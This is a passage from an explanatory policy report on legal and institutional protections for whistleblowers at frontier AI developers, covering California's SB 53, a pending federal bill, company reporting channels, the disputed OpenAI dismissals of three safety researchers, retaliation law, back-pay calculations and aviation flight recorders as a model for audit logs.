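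A law can avoid most of this risk by protecting only confidential reports to authorities and people inside the company. California's laws do this, and the federal bill would too. None of these provisions protects a public post like that of Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect public disclosure if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. That would help when a regulator has ignored a warning, but companies could reasonably ask Congress to exclude weights and technical instructions, which the public doesn't need in order to understand the danger.

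Even a confidential report can carry some legal risk. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". This immunity would not cover an engineer who gave an official her company's secret test results about a lawful plan.

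The federal bill does not clearly solve this problem. It protects a "lawful act" of providing information and doesn't mention trade secrets, so the company could argue that disclosing a trade secret about a lawful plan was not a lawful act. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the trade-secret immunity to every report the bill protects.

### How contracts silence people

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. LawAI notes that the agreements forbade even criticism that was based on publicly known facts and revealed nothing confidential.

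Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left OpenAI that spring and refused to sign. He said he stood to lose equity worth at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After the story broke, Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company promised to remove the terms from future agreements, told former employees it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the reversal to media coverage and say the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

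In July 2024, lawyers for a group of OpenAI whistleblowers sent a letter of complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC forbids companies from impeding reports to it about possible securities violations. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to rewards for tips. They asked the SEC to investigate. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already changed its departure process. Grassley's office gave the letter to reporters, and he introduced his bill ten months later.

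An agreement can silence someone even if no court would enforce it. US courts generally let adults sign away their rights, but sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower. The employee has to decide whether to report before she knows what a court would do. If she has $2 million of equity at stake, even a 10 per cent chance of losing it is an expected loss of $200,000, before legal fees. LawAI adds that some companies use very broad agreements out of caution, not to suppress warnings, and that these can deter people just as much.

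SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to prevent the reports it protects. It also bars contracts that prevent reports under section 1102.5, but only for the same small group of safety staff. Under EU and UK law, agreements that take away a whistleblower's protection have no legal effect. The federal bill would do the same for every employee and independent contractor it covers, and would let them go to the Department of Labor and then to court even if they had agreed to private arbitration.

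Gitau and colleagues want the bill to also forbid companies from impeding or discouraging protected reports, as the SEC's rule does. This would be useful because an employee who reads a confidentiality agreement without a lawyer may not know that part of it has no legal force.

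## Setting up channels for reporting concerns

The law may protect the tester when she reports the April run, but she still needs somewhere to send her report. She can use an internal channel, within the company, or an external channel, to a regulator or another outside body. In 75 per cent of successful SEC whistleblower cases in 2021, the insider had first reported internally, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI supports AI employees who want to report concerns and presses companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

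### From a report to a response

A good internal channel would work roughly like this:

1. The tester submits her report through a website that an outside firm runs. She can open it from her own computer, and it gives her a random password instead of asking for her name.
2. Within a few days the company confirms that it has received the report. She can use the confirmation later if the company denies that it knew.
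3. Someone who doesn't answer to the managers she accused decides how urgent the report is and who should investigate it.
4. The investigator secures the test records before interviewing anyone, because the first interview will warn everyone involved. The interviews cover the whole testing team, since questioning only the people who knew about April would point to her.
5. The investigator tells her the findings and lets her correct mistakes. An investigator who had looked only at the May test would wrongly clear the company.
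6. If the danger is serious, or if she disputes the outcome, the report goes to a board committee.
7. If nobody acts, she goes to a regulator. The company should have told her at the start which regulators she can approach, and that she doesn't need its permission.

Some industries give the first step to an outsider. American pilots, for example, can send confidential safety reports to NASA.

### What California and the EU require

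California's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to give their safety staff a "reasonable internal process" for reporting concerns anonymously. Staff can use it to report any danger or breach covered by the law's whistleblower protections, and they need only a good-faith belief that it exists. The company must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom that person has accused of wrongdoing.

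SB 53 doesn't require an independent investigator or set a deadline for finishing the investigation. The quarterly sharing of reports could also reveal who made them. If the chief executive had pushed for the launch but the tester accused only Hargrove, the chief executive would still receive her report and might recognise her from its details.

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, applies to companies with 50 or more workers. They must confirm receipt of a report within seven days, appoint an impartial person or department to follow up, and give feedback within three months of the confirmation. They must also keep the whistleblower's identity from unauthorised staff. Each member state decides whether companies must follow up anonymous reports.

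These deadlines come too late when a model is about to launch. Suppose the tester reports on 20 May, the day Hargrove approves a launch for 3 June. SB 53's first monthly update would be due around 20 June, and the Directive would let the company wait until 27 August to give feedback. A developer's channel therefore needs a faster process for urgent reports, with someone on call who can delay a launch while staff check the report.

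### What five companies publish

OpenAI has published the fullest policy. It released a three-page version in October 2024, after the dispute over its departure agreements, and replaced it with the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The policy covers everyone who works for the company, including contractors. They can report anonymously, orally or in writing, through a service called the Integrity Line, and OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify them.

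OpenAI's policy sets out a more rigorous process for reports of misconduct, such as fraud, than for AI safety concerns. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to confirm receipt within two working days, checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team and subject experts consider whether the right people made the decision at issue with enough information. They may leave the decision as it is, or escalate the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee. The policy says this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

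OpenAI's reason is that people can disagree about safety in good faith, and that judging such a concern takes a lot of context. This is a fair point about some complaints, such as a tester's view that ten attempts per question are too few, which interviews won't settle. But whether someone hid the April run is a question of fact that an investigator could answer. The policy is unclear about where such a report belongs. It lists noncompliance with OpenAI's safety framework as a safety concern but counts an intentional breach of safety policies as misconduct. An employee who believes a breach was intentional should say so in the report.

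AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI's new policy at least partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the old one. The policy still doesn't promise the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. It also offers no appeal and doesn't explain how independent the compliance team is from the company's lawyers and executives. AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them down.

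Anthropic has published part of its policy on reporting concerns. Its anonymous channel takes reports that the company has not complied with its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A dangerous decision that complied with the framework would fall outside this channel. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other routes, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements, but doesn't describe either as anonymous. According to AIWI, Anthropic told staff that unpublished policies cover other kinds of wrongdoing.

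At Anthropic, reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves decisions to develop and deploy models. The officer could therefore receive a complaint about a release they had approved. Anthropic reduces this conflict by letting staff take a concern to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member, though an executive who sits on the board would satisfy that wording. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones.

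Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI. xAI said in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025) that it has a private policy that applies only to its own employees.

| Company | Published policy | Scope | Anonymous reports | Who handles them | Published case numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Misconduct and AI safety concerns; all personnel | Yes | Compliance team; independence unclear | None |
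| Anthropic | In part | Noncompliance with its safety framework | Yes | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a board member if the officer is accused | No regular figures |
| Google DeepMind | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Meta | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| xAI | No | Its own employees only | Unknown | Unknown | None |

If a company doesn't publish its policy for handling concerns, outsiders can't judge a dispute about whether a reporting channel worked. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, left Google DeepMind in October 2026. He said he had made a formal protected disclosure in September about a contract clause that barred him from ever criticising the company, and that nothing changed. Google replied that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated internal channels, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest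 Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. On 30 October, nine days after Kirsch posted the clause on X, an executive told staff that Google would not enforce it against people who leave. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the company followed its own rules when it handled his disclosure.

### Do employees know and trust these channels?

AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often reporters suffer retaliation and how satisfied reporters are. The number of reports would be hard to interpret without the other figures, because a company with no reports might have no problems or might have staff who don't trust the channel. If most reporters withhold their names, distrust is the more likely explanation. Anthropic informally disclosed some usage information during a review with METR. From January 2027, California's Attorney General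 must publish a yearly summary of the reports it has reviewed from frontier developers' safety staff, but SB 53 doesn't require separate figures for each company.

There is little evidence about what employees think of these channels. AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies, but it gives no sample size or method, so the claim doesn't establish how common the problem is. The Future of Life Institute surveys companies, not employees, so its results can't establish this either. A better survey would ask a random sample of staff at each company to name the reporting channel and say whether they would use it. With 100 answers from a company, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, small enough to tell widespread trust from widespread distrust.

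### Outside routes

Reporting externally first may be safer. AIWI reports that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. If this figure and the 75 per cent for successful cases described the same group of whistleblowers, those who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation. The groups are different, so this ratio is only a rough guide. Part of the reason may be that managers can't punish someone for a report they don't know about.

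Safety staff at a frontier developer can use the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Attorney General may pass their reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests. It sets no deadline for the Attorney General to respond.

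In Europe, the AI Office accepts anonymous reports through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which opened in November 2025. A secure inbox lets its staff ask follow-up questions without learning who the reporter is. The tool is for people with a professional connection to a developer, including contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Commission doesn't say in its description that they must work in Europe. The tester could probably use it from California if her company sells the model in the EU, although EU law probably wouldn't protect her job.

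Employees can also take concerns to Congress. OpenAI's policy promises not to retaliate against staff who do so in good faith, and the pending federal bill would protect them too. However, companies don't always answer members' questions. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents with its agents when they asked, though Koch is one of AIWI's leaders and not a neutral observer. With an insider's report, members would at least know what to ask for.

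AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they raise any high-stakes concern, even internally. The company's own lawyers must act in the company's interest. An outside lawyer can work out which laws apply and how to document the problem without breaking the law.

AIWI also helps employees find free lawyers and offers them grants towards their legal defence. Through its Third Opinion service, an employee can anonymously ask an independent expert a technical question without revealing confidential information. The tester could ask whether ten attempts per question are enough to reveal a dangerous ability. But AIWI is not a public authority, so California's whistleblower laws wouldn't protect her if she gave it the test results.

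Informal contact with outsiders can be risky even for people whose work involves it. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear.

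OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also reports that Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. The three say OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company could prevent some of these disputes by telling staff in writing which outsiders they may contact, by what means and about what.

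### How a log can support a report

The tester could lose her job if she copied the April test report to prove that it exists. OpenAI's policy, for example, treats taking documents outside its IT system as theft unless the law protects it. With a good log, she could instead give a regulator the number and hash of the April entry, which would reveal almost no trade secrets. The regulator could then demand the entry from the company and check it against the hash.

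If the log has outside witnesses, the company can't remove the entry unnoticed, but it could still delete the test report. The channel should therefore protect the files a reporter cites as soon as it receives the concern, for example by extending their retention period in write-once storage.

The company should log the tester's report too, so that she can prove when it arrived. The entry needs only a hash of the report and a random number, but its timestamp could still identify her. If it shows 16:42, someone could check which employees were online then. Adding all new reports to the log once a day would make this much harder.

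### How a log can identify a reporter

The tester has to open the April entry to cite it, and the access log will record that she did. Suppose 40 people had permission to read the entry and five of them opened it in the week before her anonymous report. Without the log, a manager looking for the source would give each of the 40 a 2.5 per cent chance of being the reporter. With the log, a manager who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the reporter opened the entry that week would give each of the five a 16 per cent chance and each of the others about 0.6 per cent. One more clue, such as an objection she raised in a meeting, might be enough to identify her.

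An anonymous hotline doesn't stop a company from using file-access records to identify the person who reported a concern. OpenAI's promise about metadata covers the Integrity Line but not the company's records of who opened which file. The policy also lists improper system access as misconduct, so a company with similar rules might treat searching for evidence as misconduct. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email after an IT error made it available to her, and that she reported this within minutes. In its public statement, OpenAI doesn't say whether this contributed to her dismissal.

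Companies need access logs to catch people who steal model weights, so they can't simply stop keeping them. They can make them harder to use against a reporter:

- They can keep the access log for weights separate from the one for test results and decisions. Security staff need to search the first at any hour but seldom need the second.
- They can hide the names in the second log and require two people to approve any search that reveals them. One of the two should work for a board committee or an outside firm.
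- They can record every search, with the reason for it, in a log that has outside witnesses. If a manager asks who opened the April entry two days after the complaint, a court can later see that.
- They can send all testers a weekly copy of the new test entries, so that nobody has to open a particular one.

These measures have gaps. An administrator with direct access to the storage could read the names without using the search tool. A record of an improper search appears only after the searcher has learned who the reporter is. Security staff might also come across her name during a genuine investigation of a leak, so the company should forbid them to pass it to her managers. The weekly copies would show confidential results to more people, any of whom could leak them.

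The reporter can also lose her anonymity in ways unrelated to the company's logs. The regulator may reveal her name, as when a Japanese nuclear regulator once revealed a source's name. If her report contains a detail that only a few people knew, she should assume that the company will work out who she is, and she should see a lawyer before sending it.

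## Deciding whether a dismissal was retaliation

Suppose the company works out that the tester reported the April run, and fires her three weeks later. It says it fired her for copying a confidential test report to her own laptop, which she did. A court then has to decide whether the company fired her for the copying, for reporting the run, or for both. Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so the outcome often depends on how much each side has to prove.

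### The steps of a claim

Section 1102.6 of the California Labor Code sets the test for claims under section 1102.5, and SB 53 uses nearly the same words. The employee has to prove the first four of these points and the employer the fifth:

1. She made a protected disclosure, meaning that both the subject and the recipient of her report are ones the law covers.
2. The people who punished her knew or suspected that she had made it. An anonymous report makes this harder to prove.
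3. They fired, demoted, threatened or otherwise harmed her.
4. The report was a contributing factor, which means it played some part in their decision. It need not have been the main reason.
5. The employer would have done the same thing, for legitimate and independent reasons, if she had never reported anything.

The employee has to show that her points are more likely true than not. The employer needs clear and convincing evidence, which in California means showing that its defence is highly probable. If jurors think there is a 60 per cent chance that the company would have fired the tester for the copying alone, the company loses. If it can show that it fired three other people that year for copying files, it may well win. She would then get nothing, because a California appeals court held in 2024 that this defence defeats her whole claim.

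Many courts used a test that was harder for employees to meet until *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG and said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that PPG wouldn't have to buy back unsold stock. He reported this to PPG's ethics hotline, and PPG later fired him, citing poor sales. A federal judge applied a test from discrimination law, under which Lawson had to prove that PPG's stated reason was a pretext, and ruled against him. The California Supreme Court held unanimously that section 1102.6 replaces that test. An employee can now win even if the employer's reason is genuine, provided that the report contributed to the dismissal and the employer would not have dismissed them for that reason alone.

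In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that a whistleblower suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray, a research analyst, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew his reports, and UBS fired him soon afterwards. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jurors hadn't been asked whether UBS meant to retaliate. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, a manager who fires a whistleblower out of a sincere belief that she is bad for morale can still break the law.

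Murray's case also shows how long a claim can take. In February 2025, thirteen years after UBS fired him, the appeals court ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect" the decision to fire him, but the appeals court said they should have asked whether his report actually affected it.

Employees seldom have direct evidence of a manager's reasons, so they rely heavily on timing. Since 2024, California has presumed retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of protected activity, though the employer can rebut the presumption. The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which also covers reports under section 1102.5.

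Timing is central to former xAI engineer Devin Kim's June 2026 lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) lists retaliation under section 1102.5 as its first ground. According to a law firm's summary, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, Kim alleges that he repeatedly warned xAI's leaders about weak safeguards in its chatbot, Grok, and that the company fired him days before he was due to present his recommendations. If these allegations are true, it doesn't matter that he never gave the presentation, because section 1102.5 also protects someone whom the employer believes "may disclose" a violation. But he would still have to show that he reasonably believed xAI was breaking a law. That would be easier to show for his warnings about discrimination, which many laws forbid, than for those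 about misinformation, which is mostly legal.

### Two accounts of the OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak within weeks. Security staff questioned the three, among others, and examined their phones. About a week later, OpenAI fired each of them in a separate meeting at 2 p.m.

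Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt of the leak. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research and had worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He denies giving confidential information to The Information.

OpenAI claimed in a statement on 9 October that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and that their breach of trust extended "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" (printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI also told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The company says it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never fired anyone for raising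 concerns. It has not said publicly what the information was, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they were not the source of the leak and had no motive for it, since the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to opaque designs. They also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, an accusation they say OpenAI never put to them.

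Each of them gives a different account of the reasons:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation. He says OpenAI told him, only orally, that he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. He had written to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. He says the rules for the investigation were still changing and he did his best to follow them.
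- Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he discussed a proposal with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to speak to Greenblatt, and sent him a version without company secrets. OpenAI told him, he says, that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
- Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked nearly a year earlier for IT staff to remove it. The messages arrived mixed with her own, and she reported the sensitive one she opened by accident. An OpenAI spokeswoman told reporters that the company "didn't have a problem with the access itself", as Hindustan Times paraphrases her.

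Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI also cited their disappearing Signal messages. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. The phone inspections may have been legal. California generally bars employers from demanding access to personal messages, except those an employer reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation.

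### Which of their communications would SB 53 cover?

All three probably count as safety staff under SB 53. Whether they made a protected disclosure is harder to determine, because the law lists who may receive one. The table covers the communications that they or reporters have described.

| Communication | Does SB 53 cover the recipient? | Does it cover the subject? |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's internal complaint that METR would get too little access | Yes, if he told a manager or another safety employee with authority to act | Doubtful, unless he linked it to a specific danger or a breach of SB 53 |
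| Korbak's messages to Greenblatt and METR | No | Irrelevant |
| Balesni's Slack post linking to Greenblatt's proposal against opaque designs | Probably, since the channel included the chief scientist | Doubtful, because the proposal concerned future designs |
| Balesni's talks with a board member and a senior executive | Probably | Possible, if he described a specific and substantial danger |
| Balesni's proposal, as sent to Greenblatt | No | Irrelevant |
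| Wang's report that she had opened an executive's email | Probably | No, it concerned an IT fault |
| Wang's signature on a public letter calling for slower AI development | No | Irrelevant |

The letter to OpenAI's safety bodies can't have caused the dismissals because the three sent it afterwards.

SB 53 therefore doesn't protect their contact with outside evaluators, which has attracted most public attention. Koch and two co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. This is a reasonable criticism of OpenAI, but section 1102.5 doesn't cover reports to METR or Redwood either. A legal claim would have to rest on what the three who were fired told people inside the company.

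Section 1102.5 could help if, for example, OpenAI's published safety framework had promised to keep its models' reasoning readable and one of the three had warned a manager that a new design would break that promise. Neither side has published the internal warnings, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the three gave such a warning.

If a court found that there had been a protected disclosure, the next steps would be easier. OpenAI's leaders knew about at least some of the internal debates, and firing someone is clearly a punishment. The 90-day period would run from 3 July to the dismissals, so it would cover Balesni's proposal in August and the arguments over METR's access.

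OpenAI could answer that the leak explains the timing. The three had argued openly for months and kept their jobs, and OpenAI fired them only after an article disclosed its secrets. This argument would be strong if the investigation had found that they mishandled secrets, but weaker if OpenAI never linked them to the leak and relied on Signal messages like those others had sent without punishment.

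Courts also look for inconsistencies in an employer's reasons. OpenAI's comment that it had no problem with Wang's email access seems to conflict with what she says it told her. Both could be true if OpenAI objected to what she did with an email rather than to her having access. Vague public statements are weak evidence of pretext, because a company has good legal reasons not to describe a former employee's misconduct in public.

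No court has ruled on any of this, and the public evidence isn't enough to predict how one would. These records would probably decide the matter:

- each researcher's internal warnings, with dates and recipients
- the Signal messages, or whatever survives of them, and the security team's notes on the phones
- the rules on outside contacts that summer, Balesni's permission to speak to Greenblatt, and the terms of METR's access
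- the investigation file, including everyone questioned and any finding about the leak
- messages between the people who decided on the dismissals, especially any from before 1 September
- OpenAI's treatment of other staff who used Signal or opened someone else's email
- Wang's requests to the IT department and the mailbox's access log

The messages from before September matter because a manager who was discussing in August how to remove Balesni couldn't have been reacting to the article. The treatment of other staff matters most for the fifth step. If OpenAI kept a product engineer who had used Signal in the same way, it would struggle to show that it would have fired Korbak anyway. Because OpenAI has to prove that point, lost messages could also hurt its case, unless jurors thought the researchers had deleted them to hide something.

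### Did OpenAI answer Congress?

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the firing of people they called "apparent whistleblowers". *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. The lawmakers, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wanted to know what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

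Neither OpenAI nor Casar appears to have published a reply by early December, though OpenAI may have sent one privately. There is no public sign that any of the three has brought a claim. This isn't strong evidence that they won't, because they have until October 2029 to sue under section 1102.5, and a private arbitration could begin without the public knowing.

In a separate matter, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law, not whistleblower law, but it alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If one of the three had warned a manager about the same failures, that allegation could help show that the warning was reasonable.

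### Two earlier disputes at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In 2023 he had warned colleagues that the Chinese authorities could gain access to OpenAI's technology, according to a Reuters report cited in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had sent board members a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI had cited the memo when it fired him. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

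If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the memo was clearly a contributing factor. But he would probably still have lost under section 1102.5, because poor security against foreign spies is not in itself illegal, and SB 53 didn't exist yet. The pending federal bill would protect such a report.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed its vice-president for product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation false, and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The stated reason was unrelated to the disputed product, so the case would depend largely on how well the discrimination investigation was conducted and whether it began before she objected.

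These cases don't establish a pattern of retaliation, because the facts of each are disputed and outsiders hear only about dismissals that someone makes public. In each, OpenAI's explanation and the employee's could both be partly true, and the contributing-factor test exists for cases like that.

### Deadlines, courts and remedies

The federal bill would use the same contributing-factor test, so *Murray* would probably guide courts in applying it. The bill differs from California law mainly in procedure and in how much an employee can recover.

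| | California law | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | One year to complain to the state Labor Commissioner; three years to sue under section 1102.5 | Six years from the retaliation or three from learning the key facts, whichever is later, up to ten |
| Where to bring a claim | Labor Commissioner or state court | Department of Labor, then federal court if there is no final decision within 180 days |
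| Private arbitration | Employers can usually enforce an agreement signed in advance | Employers could not enforce such an agreement |
| 90-day presumption | Yes | No |
| Back pay | Once | Twice, with interest |
| Other remedies | Reinstatement, damages, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 under section 1102.5, and sometimes punitive damages | Reinstatement, damages and litigation costs |
| Protection during the case | A court can order it temporarily | No express provision |

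Arbitration has no jury, and the parties have little right to appeal. The hearings are usually private, so the public would probably learn little about a safety dispute that went to arbitration, even if the employee won. California tried to stop employers from making arbitration agreements a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court blocked the law in 2023.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add California's 90-day presumption to the bill, along with temporary court orders that keep whistleblowers in their jobs while their cases continue. These orders would be especially useful to safety researchers, because a researcher who wins her job back after three years will know little about the models the company is building by then.

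### When doubled back pay falls short

Doubled back pay may not cover much of what a dismissed employee loses, because AI companies pay much of their compensation in equity that vests over several years. An employee who loses her job usually forfeits the part that hasn't vested. According to self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues, median pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. The bill doesn't mention equity, and courts disagree about whether unvested equity counts as back pay. A California appeals court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages.

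Consider a senior researcher with a salary of $300,000 and $3 million of unvested equity, which would vest evenly over three years. The company fires her, she wins her case two years later, and she doesn't go back. Any new job pays the same salary but no equity. If the court counts only wages as back pay, the result depends on how quickly she finds work, because courts normally subtract what she earned elsewhere:

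| New job | Lost wages | Lost equity | Total loss | Doubled back pay | Share of loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None within two years | $600,000 | $3 million | $3.6 million | $1.2 million | 33% |
| After six months | $150,000 | $3 million | $3.15 million | $300,000 | 10% |
| Immediately | $0 | $3 million | $3 million | $0 | 0% |

More generally, doubled back pay covers her whole loss only if her lost wages, *W*, are at least as large as her lost equity, *E*, because 2*W* ≥ *W* + *E* only when *W* ≥ *E*. A skilled researcher who finds another job within weeks will almost never meet that condition. If an engineer on Anthropic's median pay, with half of it in equity and three years left to vest, stayed out of work for two years, doubled back pay would cover about 80 per cent of her loss.

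The result changes if the court counts equity as back pay. By the time of the judgment, $2 million of the senior researcher's equity would have vested. Doubling that alone would give her $4 million, which is more than she lost even if she had found a new job immediately. She could also ask for the equity as ordinary damages, under either the bill or California law, but Gitau and colleagues note that courts have often called such damages speculative. Private company shares are hard to value, and the two sides would probably disagree about whether to value them on the day of the dismissal or the day of the judgment.

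Gitau and colleagues propose a simple amendment that would count equity as part of the back pay to be doubled. They also suggest fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $200 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The fines would deter companies far more than any payment to one employee, but they would also give companies a strong reason to oppose the bill. The equity amendment would cost companies much less, and a researcher deciding whether to report would no longer have to guess how a court will treat the equity that makes up most of her savings.

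## Flight recorders and protected reports in aviation

US airliners have carried cockpit voice recorders since 1966. Pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence since 1976, and a federal law has protected aviation whistleblowers since 2000. The recorders and confidential reports have served investigators well, but the whistleblower law has done much less for workers who accuse their own managers. The tester in the invented case is more like those workers than like a pilot who reports misreading a chart.

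### What the recorders store

A large airliner carries two recorders, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the agency that investigates US air crashes, describes in *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*. On a newly built aircraft, the flight data recorder stores at least 88 measurements, such as altitude, airspeed and heading. Some recorders store more than 1,000 others, such as flap positions and smoke alarms. The voice recorder picks up the pilots' voices, radio calls and other cockpit sounds, from which investigators can often work out the engine speed or when the landing gear came down.

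Both recorders usually sit in the tail, where they are most likely to survive a crash. They can withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity for 6.5 milliseconds, a fire at 1,100°C for 30 minutes, and the pressure 20,000 feet under water. Water switches on a beacon that sends out a sound signal for 30 days.

These protections are physical. Aviation guards against a dishonest owner mainly by having investigators take both recorders to an NTSB laboratory straight after an accident. An AI developer's log normally stays with the developer.

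A recorder can also fail without anyone noticing. *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders*, a 1980s rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, describes the agency's review of National Transportation Safety Board cases from January 1983 to February 1986. In 37 cases, or 48 per cent, at least one of the recorder's measurements had stopped working properly before the accident or incident. Many of these recorders were an old type that scratched data onto metal foil, and the FAA required airlines to replace them with digital ones. AI developers should likewise test their logs regularly, for example by checking whether they can reconstruct a past release from the log alone.

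### Who may hear the pilots' voices

After an accident, a committee listens to the voice recording and writes a transcript. The committee usually includes people from the NTSB, the FAA, the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers, and the pilots' union. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the NTSB may not release the audio to the public. It must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports.

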